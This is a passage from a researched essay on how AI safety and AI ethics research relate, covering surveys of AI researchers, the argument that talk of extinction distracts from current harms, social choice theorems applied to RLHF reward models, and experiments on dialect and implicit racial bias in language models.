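A review of the safety literature gives a different impression of the field. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined whether AI safety research is mainly about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from eleven influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found.

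Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the AI safety papers they reviewed into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, for example a classifier that fails when some of its training examples have the wrong label. The next largest covered poor monitoring, including systems whose workings nobody can inspect. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included arguments about superintelligent machines and work on whether a machine would let people correct it. They conclude that AI safety continues an older engineering tradition of making aircraft, medicines and software reliable, and that defining it by existential risk shuts out people who do this work.

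Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method favours that conclusion. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data by researchers who may never have thought of themselves as part of the AI safety community. The databases they used also leave out most preprints and online forums, where much of the writing about catastrophe appears, a gap they acknowledge.

The review is less informative about how safety relates to present-day harms. The search terms did not include fairness or discrimination, and the reviewers excluded papers that applied only to one particular use of AI, which would remove many audits of hiring or medical software. Privacy violations still appear in the categories for poor monitoring and badly specified systems. The category closest to preference aggregation covers failures to keep a system under control. It includes mismatches between a system's goals and human preferences,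 and one of its representative papers is about training a language model with human feedback. The search ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the research on voting rules for language models was published.

The review and the co-authorship study can both be right, because most safety researchers may study faults in existing systems and still rarely write papers with ethics researchers. If so, disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive doesn't explain the separation well, since much of the work on both sides is about systems that exist now.

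### What AI researchers expect and what worries them

Surveys can test more directly whether people who expect advanced AI have different concerns, and four relevant ones were published in 2025 and 2026. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked for forecasts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked about beliefs behind concern and scepticism. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) let researchers describe their main worry in their own words. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

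| Survey | When | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | 4.3% |
| Field | Published February 2025 | 111, mostly academics | 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk | 20% of the 826 invitations they could track |

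O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 99,516 people invited, they analysed answers from 4.3%, the figure given in the table.

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same state of the world, so a researcher's "timeline" depends heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns of such framing effects and adds that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field. The answers also predate three years of rapid progress, so they are better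 evidence of how much researchers disagree than of what they expect now.

The median estimate in the same survey was 5% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control over the future. A common objection is that worried people were more likely to take part. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%.

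Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another objection, which is harder to answer. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey took no names from FAccT or from AIES, another conference on AI and ethics. The survey therefore undersamples the people whose timelines would matter most to the usual account.

Field found that 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must have agreed with both statements. Safety researchers disagreed most strongly with the first, but only about ten or fewer of them took part, most from a single fellowship programme.

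The survey also asked about Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that introduced preference aggregation to AI. Of all respondents, 77% had never heard of it or knew only its name. Researchers who do not know what the proposal is cannot have rejected it because of a long timeline, so many probably never considered aggregation, at least in its original form.

O'Donovan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether beliefs about AGI are associated with particular worries. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Bias (4.5%), privacy (4.0%), alignment and control (4.0%) and existential risk (3.4%) were less common.

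The last figure comes from a question that allowed only one answer, which makes every worry look rare. The survey team presents it as a corrective to talk of extinction, but by the same standard, few researchers worry about discrimination. When researchers could choose several harms from a list, 65% chose the use of personal data without consent, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. The team also wrote, in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that the figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", because others worry about the control of advanced systems. Only 0.1% named a lack of public participation, the category closest to aggregation.

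About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% to 1%), as the usual account predicts, but they were also more likely to name privacy (5% to 2%). They were less likely to name hype (2% to 10%). Gender was a better predictor of worry about bias, which 8% of women and 4% of men named. People who believe AGI is inevitable may not expect it soon, and people may not research what worries them most. Still, if expecting advanced AI drew people's attention away from present-day harms, those who thought AGI inevitable should not have been more worried about privacy.

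Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings, see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons, and may then change their own. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that each risk might cause by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Even with practical safeguards, their average estimate of that chance was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy.

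On this measure, a present-day harm can also be a possible catastrophe. The estimates may be too high, because experts rated only risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most, and some had volunteered for the study. Saeri and colleagues note that participants in forecasting tournaments gave catastrophes much lower probabilities, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although one tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people.

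When everyone could choose three top concerns from the whole list, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the concentration of power (23.5%). In a 2026 survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, top concerns included job losses, democratic decline and the capture of regulators by AI companies. Many of these concerns are about neither extinction nor discrimination, injury or privacy. The concentration of power is closely related to the question behind preference aggregation, which is whose wishes a powerful system will follow, but the list of 24 risks has no separate entry for that question.

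### Whether talk of extinction distracts from current harms

According to the distraction argument, warnings about extinction take up much of people's limited attention. Attention shapes what governments regulate, what funders pay for and what researchers study, so the people whom AI systems already harm get less help. Some who make the argument add that this suits technology companies, because a debate about future machines puts less pressure on the products they sell now.

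In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, cites it alongside a *Washington Post* article, published a week later, that was dismissive of existential risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords took a similar view. The Lords said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, but did not rule out catastrophe.

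Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first part of the argument in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Of four groups, one read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

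Participants in every group of the June experiment thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons.

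The only sign of distraction came in the May experiment, where participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual cutoff of 0.05). In the June experiment, which had more participants, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which was also not significant. If a few headlines do reduce concern about immediate harms, the effect is probably small.

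However, ratings are a weak test of a claim about scarce attention, because someone can give every harm a nine. The first two experiments also asked participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their verdict on the ratings. The experiments also could not show what happens when a newspaper runs a story about extinction instead of one about biased software, because the control group read no headlines. Five headlines in one sitting are also much less exposure than years of news coverage. Hoes was suitably cautious in her summary, which the University of Zurich published, saying that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

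Other evidence suggests that extinction does not compete especially strongly for public concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their organisations, which include campaign groups and a communications agency, have an interest in which message works but no obvious reason to play down an effective one. O’Donovan and colleagues also found that AI researchers and the British public chose the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

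### Money, policy and researchers' time

The distraction argument concerns money and researchers' time as well as public concern. A voter can worry about extinction and discrimination at once, but a foundation cannot give the same grant to two projects, and a doctoral student cannot write two theses in the same years. Funders and students also may not share the public's priorities. The experiments' findings about public opinion could therefore be correct even if money and time move away from present-day harms.

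The best evidence on researchers' time is Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers, in which safety's share rose steeply and ethics' share did not shrink. Safety could still have slowed the growth of ethics by attracting people who would otherwise have gone into it. Shifts between the fields are also harder to judge because some researchers in the co-authorship study publish on both subjects and so have not left either.

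Company policy gives the argument more support, since most AI companies' safety frameworks cover catastrophic risks but not discrimination. But companies might have left out discrimination even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Roytburg and Miller say that international reports on AI safety also largely neglect bias and fairness. Saeri and colleagues, however, describe one of these reports, the *International AI Safety Report*, as covering threats from algorithmic bias to loss of control. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a report can mention bias but give it little space.

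There is much less evidence about money. AI Impacts says it has easily found funding for its surveys, including about $100,000 to pay respondents, but one organisation's experience does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to research on discrimination. *Expert Survey* (2025), which ranks 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, warns that the most visible laboratories and approaches may crowd out more valuable work. That competition is within technical safety research, and similar competition could occur within ethics.

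Whether a grant for existential risk reduces funding for work on present-day harms depends on the funder. If a foundation has a fixed budget for all work on AI, more money for one subject means less for another. But a donor who cares only about extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic research, in which case work on present-day harms loses no funding. Testing the distraction argument as it applies to money would require tracing what funders supported before they took up existential risk and what they cut afterwards.

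## What theorems about voting imply for people at risk of harm

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules for combining people's preferences. If a company derives a standard for its chatbot from conflicting ratings, the theory can show when that standard will favour an output that harms some of the people the chatbot serves.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three people rank three outputs. Ana's ranking is A > B > C, Ben's is B > C > A, and Cleo's is C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever output wins, two people prefer the same alternative to it.

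The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking, and set four conditions. The collective ranking must contain no cycles. If everyone prefers A to B, it must put A above B. The order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, and not on how they rank other options (economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives). No single person may dictate the result. With three or more options, no rule satisfies all four conditions.

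In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies the theorem to the raters who train language models. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI with everyone by democratic means, and recommends that companies publish the rule they use. The theorem supports the recommendation better than the conclusion, because designers still have many rules to choose from. Each rule breaks one of the theorem's conditions for some sets of rankings, and publishing the rule would let outsiders see which condition it breaks. Designers can also avoid the problem by asking people how strongly they feel, or by accepting a partial ordering, which leaves some comparisons undecided.

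Arrow's conditions offer little protection to people at risk of harm. As Mishra notes, a rule that gave all the power to two raters would satisfy his condition against dictatorship. Rankings also leave out what matters most about harm, because they show that someone puts option A last but not whether it bores her or demeans her.

It is unclear how often raters' preferences form cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that cycles become almost certain at large scale under one model of how preferences vary. But with three options and rankings drawn at random, the chance of a cycle stays below 10% however many raters take part. People who share values should produce fewer cycles.

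### The voting rule inside a reward model

A reward model cannot produce a cycle, because it gives every output a single score. Halpern and colleagues set out a proof that in an idealised case these scores rank outputs exactly as the Borda rule does, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. The idealised case has unlimited comparisons and lets training set each output's score separately. An output's Borda score is

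Borda(*y*) = the average of *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) over the other outputs *z*,

where *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) is the share of raters who prefer *y* to *z*.

The proof starts from the fact that, once training is complete, no small change to any score *r*(*y*) would fit the raters' choices better. That is true only when the win rate that the model predicts for *y* equals the actual one:

average over *z* of 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))) = Borda(*y*)

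If each output also counts as tying with itself, the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of *r*(*y*) for every output, so an output with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo had the equation in 1929, in work on ranking tournament players. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF with raters who want different things.

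Suppose that 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and that 40% rank B over C over A, because A demeans them. If an option's score is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the others, A scores 0.60, B scores 0.70 (the average of 40% against A and 100% against C), and C scores 0.20. B wins, although a majority prefers A. The reward model also gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's, which implies that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A.

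The Borda rule protects the 40% here because it favours broadly acceptable outputs over divisive ones. If the majority's share is *p*, A scores *p* and B scores 1 − *p*/2, so A wins and the minority loses this protection once the majority exceeds two thirds.

With only two outputs, the Borda rule is majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Training on users' ratings makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This slightly improves the advice for most users and badly hurts those who need the money.

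### Near-copies, missing outputs and missing raters

Adding a near-copy of A, which everyone ranks just below the original, makes A the winner, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. A beats its copy every time, so its score rises to 0.73. B now faces a second output that most raters prefer to it, so its score falls to 0.60. If raters instead split evenly between A and its copies, three copies are enough for A to win.

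In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that standard reward training is sensitive to near-copies in this way. They also ran a small test in which a language model answered the prompt "Describe Paris" and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original answers gave the highest scores to answers about romance. When the researchers added near-copies to the training data, answers about art scored highest instead. Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of a few common answers, so the problem could arise unintentionally, but the researchers do not know how often it does.

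Their remedy is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other, so that an answer and its copy share the weight the answer had alone. They prove that this works if raters respond almost identically to near-identical answers. In the example, if A and its copy split A's weight and raters have no preference between them, B wins again, by 0.63 to 0.57 (counting each answer as tying with itself). But if everyone prefers the original to the copy, A still wins, by 0.65 to 0.63.

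Leaving out an output can matter as much as adding one. If the company never shows C to raters, A beats B by 0.60 to 0.40, even though every rater prefers B to C. Arrow's independence condition forbids the choice between A and B from depending on a third option, but here that dependence protected the minority.

The choice of raters also affects the winner. If the demeaned group is 40% of users but only 30% of raters, A wins 0.70 to 0.65. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled choices of unrepresentative contractors does not follow society's preferences. Mishra reports that about half of the raters OpenAI had described by 2023 were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and that OpenAI selected raters who agreed with its researchers.

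The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes how such a gap could widen. Its example is an AI assistant that helps academics review papers. If the designers learn mostly from people who write long reviews, they hear less from junior researchers, carers and people writing in a second language. The assistant then serves these groups worse, so they use it less and supply even less data. In the course's simple model, a 10% initial advantage for one group grows to 40% after 15 rounds. The model assumes that small advantages in data bring more than proportional gains in quality.

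### Rules that protect the worst-off group

A designer could instead score each output separately for each group. The score is the share of other outputs that the group ranks below it, and the designer chooses the output whose lowest group score is highest. For the 60%, A scores 1, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0. For the 40%, B scores 1, C scores 0.5 and A scores 0. B wins because its lowest score is 0.5, while A and C each have a lowest score of 0. Group size does not affect the result, so B wins even if the demeaned group is only 1% of raters.

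This rule is also sensitive to copies. With one near-copy of A, A and B tie, and with two, A wins. The table compares the results for the same two rankings.

| Rule and circumstances | Winner | Score against the other of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Borda, 60% and 40% | B | 0.70 to 0.60 |
| Borda, one near-copy of A | A | 0.73 to 0.60 |
| Borda, C never shown | A | 0.60 to 0.40 |
| Borda, demeaned group only 30% of raters | A | 0.70 to 0.65 |
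| Most majority contests won | A | 2 to 1 |
| Worst-off group's score | B | 0.50 to 0 |
| Worst-off group's score, two near-copies of A | A | 0.50 to 0.25 |

Whether the 40% escape the demeaning output depends on the rule, which outputs raters see, and who the raters are. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training. In the ideal case this produces the rule in the fifth row, which ranks outputs by how many others they beat in a majority vote, so A wins.

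Ignoring group size can also let a few malicious raters change the outcome. Suppose 99% of raters rank B over C over A, while 1% rank A over C over B because they enjoy seeing others demeaned. The rule then picks C, so the 1% deny everyone else their first choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. To protect people at risk in particular, a designer has to decide which objections are about harm, and the rankings do not contain that information.

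The rule also requires the company to know which rater belongs to which group. With only one anonymous comparison from each rater, the company cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two outputs from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to distinguish them, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. Recording raters' race or income would also help, but it creates a privacy risk.

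Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a method that needs no group labels. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each response, which is wide where raters' standards conflict, and they judge the response by the low end of the range. They trained the model on data in which some ratings were for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then tested it on prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, each paired with one safe and one harmful response. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for theirs. Their model judged helpfulness correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The conflict in this test was between two sets of instructions, so the results are only indirect evidence about conflicts between social groups.

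Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose maximising total welfare within limits on how much any person or group may lose. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case. They assume that the value a person places on an output is a weighted sum of its features. A single list of numbers then summarises a system's effects on everyone, and finding the best system within the limits becomes a standard optimisation problem. They measure welfare against a system that picks between two outputs at random, so a group could do better than this baseline and still often see outputs that demean it.

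### How much welfare a rule can lose

Rankings can hide large differences in how much people stand to gain or lose. Suppose 60% of voters value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40% value B at 1 and A at 0. The average value is 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B. Now suppose the 60% value B at only 0.1, and the 40% value A at 0.9. The averages become 0.96 for A and 0.46 for B. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must pick the option with the lower average in one of them.

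Social choice theorists measure this loss by a rule's "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value that the rule achieves. Choosing A in the first case gives a ratio of 0.94/0.60, or about 1.6. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated distortion for methods of training language models. They assume that a rater chooses more reliably between two outputs when the outputs differ more in value to that rater, so the pattern of choices gives some information about how strongly people feel. A parameter *β* measures how reliable the choices are.

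No rule can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*^−*β*)/(1 − *e*^−*β*)

if each rater makes one comparison. For a rater who picks the worst possible output over the best 1% of the time, *β* is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34. Even the best rule can then promise only about 43% of the achievable average.

The proof uses a population much like the one in the Pell Grant example. A small minority values one output highly and the others not at all, while everyone else slightly prefers the others. Gölz and colleagues balance the groups so that every comparison splits evenly, which makes it impossible to tell from the comparisons which output the minority needs.

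A method called Nash learning from human feedback meets this limit. It trains the model to do at least as well as any alternative in pairwise comparisons, without relying on a single score. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, it would produce A, B and C equally often. Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee of about 5.5 at the same *β*, and only if training can move the model any distance from its starting point. If that distance is limited, the loss can grow exponentially with *β*. In the case Gölz and colleagues construct to show this, the large majority loses out because raters mostly compare outputs with one that the model almost never produces.

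A guarantee of high average utility does not protect a minority. In the 60–40 example, A beats both other outputs in a majority vote, so Nash learning would always produce A, the demeaning output, whereas the Borda rule picks B. Gölz and colleagues themselves call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient".

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which each group should do nearly as well as it would under the best policy for that group alone. The designer has to name the groups in advance, and the guarantee concerns average welfare over many responses. Tossing a coin between A and B would give each group at least half the welfare it would get from its favourite output, but the 40% would still get A half the time.

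### Manipulating the result

Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. In the Borda example, the 60% could pretend to prefer C to B. B's score would fall to 0.40 and C's would rise to 0.50, so A would win with 0.60. This is risky, because if the 40% expected it and ranked C first, C would win with 0.70, and the majority would get the output it likes least. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that under common conditions no reasonable voting rule removes the incentive to misreport.

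Choosing one rater at random and following that person's wishes removes the incentive to misreport preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to build such a rule into a single model. But honest reporting doesn't protect people from harm, and in the example this rule would produce A 60% of the time.

People can also manipulate the result before anyone votes. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, distinguishes three decisions behind any collective value: whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. A designer could count only allies, ask loaded questions, or group the answers to favour one side, as politicians do when they gerrymander electoral districts. Outsiders could hack the system, keep opponents from taking part or, in the extreme case, kill them, which would remove their values from any system that counts only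 the living.

Baum connects this to algorithmic bias. Genocide made Indigenous peoples a small minority in the Americas. They tend to value future generations and nonhuman life more than other populations do. An AI system that gives every living person an equal say can therefore perpetuate the injustice of the genocide, because it gives those values less weight than they would otherwise have had. Baum argues that designers need a separate ethical standard for judging manipulation, because manipulated collective values cannot be used to judge whether the manipulation was acceptable.

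Baum wrote in 2024 that AI systems using social choice were uncommon and mostly for research. That is true of systems that deliberately apply a voting rule, but companies that pool raters' choices already make all three decisions, usually without describing them as ethical.

### Individual rights against unanimous preferences

Privacy is usually treated as a right, and a right is supposed to hold even when other people would prefer to override it. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that rights can conflict even with a preference that everyone shares. No rule for combining preferences can work for every set of preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and let at least two people each decide one private matter.

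Suppose Maya and her brother Jonas have an inherited illness, and an AI health service could learn from one of their medical records. Maya wants the service to use neither record. If it must use one, she would rather it use hers, because she thinks Jonas would regret sharing his. Jonas wants the service to use Maya's record, which is more complete, but he would rather it use his than neither.

Maya has the right to decide whether the service uses her record or none, and she chooses none. Jonas has the same right over his record, and he chooses to share it. Respecting both rights means using Jonas's record, but both of them would rather the service used Maya's. Each of the three options therefore loses to another, because of either someone's right or their shared preference.

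One way out is for Maya to agree to share her record if Jonas keeps his private. Another is to ignore what each thinks about the other's record. The Stanford course uses Sen's term "nosy" for preferences about other people's choices. Ignoring nosy preferences would protect privacy, but it could expose people to discrimination. If a user asks a chatbot for a joke that demeans a minority, a member of that minority who objects also has a nosy preference. The course therefore recommends overriding a user's wishes when they seriously harm third parties, which requires a judgement about harm that cannot be based on preferences alone.

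Mishra uses Sen's theorem to argue that aligning AI with everyone through RLHF is impossible, and that companies should build systems for particular groups instead. Mishra's example has two raters and three statements about whether a political party is fascist. As written, the example contains no conflict, because choosing the statement that the party is not fascist satisfies all of its conditions. A conflict would arise only if the other rater also had the right to decide between that statement and its opposite.

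The general conclusion is also too strong. Sen's theorem applies when everyone must live with the same outcome, but a chatbot can answer each user differently. It can keep racist language out of its answers to a student who does not want to see it, without anyone else losing a right. The theorem applies better to shared decisions, such as whether to train on a family's genetic data, which reveals something about relatives who never agreed to its use.

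### Impossibility results for fairness measures

Researchers who study discrimination also have impossibility results. Suppose software predicts which defendants the police will arrest again. In one group of 100 people, the police rearrest 50, and the software flags 50, 40 of them correctly. In another group of 100, the police rearrest 20, and the software flags 20, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of the flags are correct, and the software flags 80% of the people whom the police rearrest. But among people who are not rearrested, it wrongly flags 20% in the first group (10 of 50) and only 5% in the second (4 of 80).

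No adjustment can remove every such difference. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved in 2017 that a predictor cannot both be calibrated, meaning that its scores are equally trustworthy for each group, and have equal error rates across groups. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) gives the main exceptions, which are perfect prediction and groups with the same underlying rate. In *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues found that a calibrated predictor can equalise one type of error, but does no better than it would with some of its predictions replaced by random ones. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the study of such conflicts to every finite checklist of fairness criteria.

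*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) likens impossibility results about group fairness to Arrow's theorem. In both, several conditions that each seem reasonable cannot all hold, so designers have to choose between them, and they may do so without noticing. For example, ordinary reward training applies something close to the Borda rule. Similarly, *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* shows that training a predictor for accuracy alone often makes it calibrated, which usually leads to unequal errors when groups differ in their underlying rates.

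Arrow's theorem differs from the fairness results in other ways. It is about combining people's preferences, while the fairness results compare predictions with outcomes and don't involve preferences. Arrow also requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, though many actual sets cause no conflict, such as when everyone ranks the outputs the same way. The fairness conflict arises within a single dataset whenever the groups' rates differ and prediction is imperfect, which is nearly always the case.

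Extra information helps more with Arrow's theorem than with conflicts between fairness measures. A designer who knows how strongly people feel can avoid the theorem's limits, because it assumes that only rankings are available. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* finds that the conflicts it studies, between ways of measuring benefit to groups, remain even with such information. In the example of the defendants, better data would reduce the number of errors, but the conflict would disappear only with perfect prediction.

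Some writers deny that the fairness conflict is a moral dilemma. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal rates of false alarms are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure, so a calibrated system with unequal rates can still be fair. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) examines whether fairness requires calibration. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) keeps both conditions, but applies calibration to the risk scores and equal error rates to the decisions based on them.

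A company could choose a fairness measure by letting people vote on which kind of error to equalise across groups. It would then need a rule for counting the votes, and it would still have to decide how to protect people at high risk of a false alarm, who might be a minority of the voters.

### From theorems to trained models

The Borda result applies to a reward model that can score each output independently. Real reward models compute every score from the same set of parameters, so that they can score responses no rater has seen. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that sharing parameters can make a model rank one response above another even though every rater prefers the second. Training may get the unanimous comparison wrong in order to fit many others well. A minority's objection could then have no effect even if the majority shares it.

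The chatbot's behaviour also depends on the model it started from. In the 60–40 example, B's reward is about 0.3 higher than A's. Suppose the original model produced A nine times as often as B. If training follows the rewards only weakly (*β* = 1, where *β* is now the strength of training), the new model will produce A more than six times as often as B. If training follows them strongly (*β* = 10), it will produce B more than twice as often as A. The same ranking can therefore lead to opposite results for the people whom A demeans.

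Most of these theorems describe what can happen in the worst case and give little information about how often it happens. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that universal guarantees can be too pessimistic, because they rule out methods that work well on realistic data. They can also be too optimistic, because a rule may fail when people respond strategically or when conditions differ from those its designers assumed. Theorems also cannot identify which outputs are demeaning. Researchers have to test a particular chatbot to learn whether preference training has made it more or less biased.

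## Experiments on whether preference training reduces or adds to harm

A chatbot may treat a group badly because of the rule used to combine its raters' choices, who the raters were, or the text it learned from before anyone rated it. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the others fixed. Most experiments instead compare finished models, or compare a model before and after all of its post-training, the stage in which developers turn a program that predicts text into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example answers, followed by training on people's preferences.

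### Dialect prejudice before and after feedback

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested twelve versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They showed each model a tweet in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or in standard American English, such as "I am so happy", and asked what its author was like. The prompts never mentioned race. In one version of the test, the two tweets had the same meaning, so only the dialect could explain a difference in the answers.

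The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that GPT-4's strongest associations with African Americans included "passionate" and "intelligent" when it was asked about them directly, but "suspicious" and "aggressive" when it was judging people who wrote in African American English. The preprint also describes hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a single text. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In first-degree murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

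Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They scored the models' associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Open associations with African Americans improved from −0.22 to 1.05, while hidden associations with African American English went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between open and hidden associations therefore widened, but the test gives no good evidence that feedback made the hidden prejudice worse. GPT-3.5 had also received other training that GPT-3 had not, so feedback may not account for all of the improvement in open associations.

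*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after post-training, so both versions had the same pretraining. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, "black" goes with "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Post-training cut biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised them on the implicit prompts from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random pairing would give 50%.

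The words "black" and "white" also name colours, so this result does not prove that post-training adds hidden racism. Sun and colleagues looked at the models' internal activity and found that the post-trained model mostly treated the words as colours in the implicit prompts. They think its safeguards failed to respond because the model was not processing the words as references to race. Part of the measured bias may also have been about colours rather than people. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained model gave the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time. Dialect in tweets is a better test of hidden prejudice because it avoids this ambiguity.

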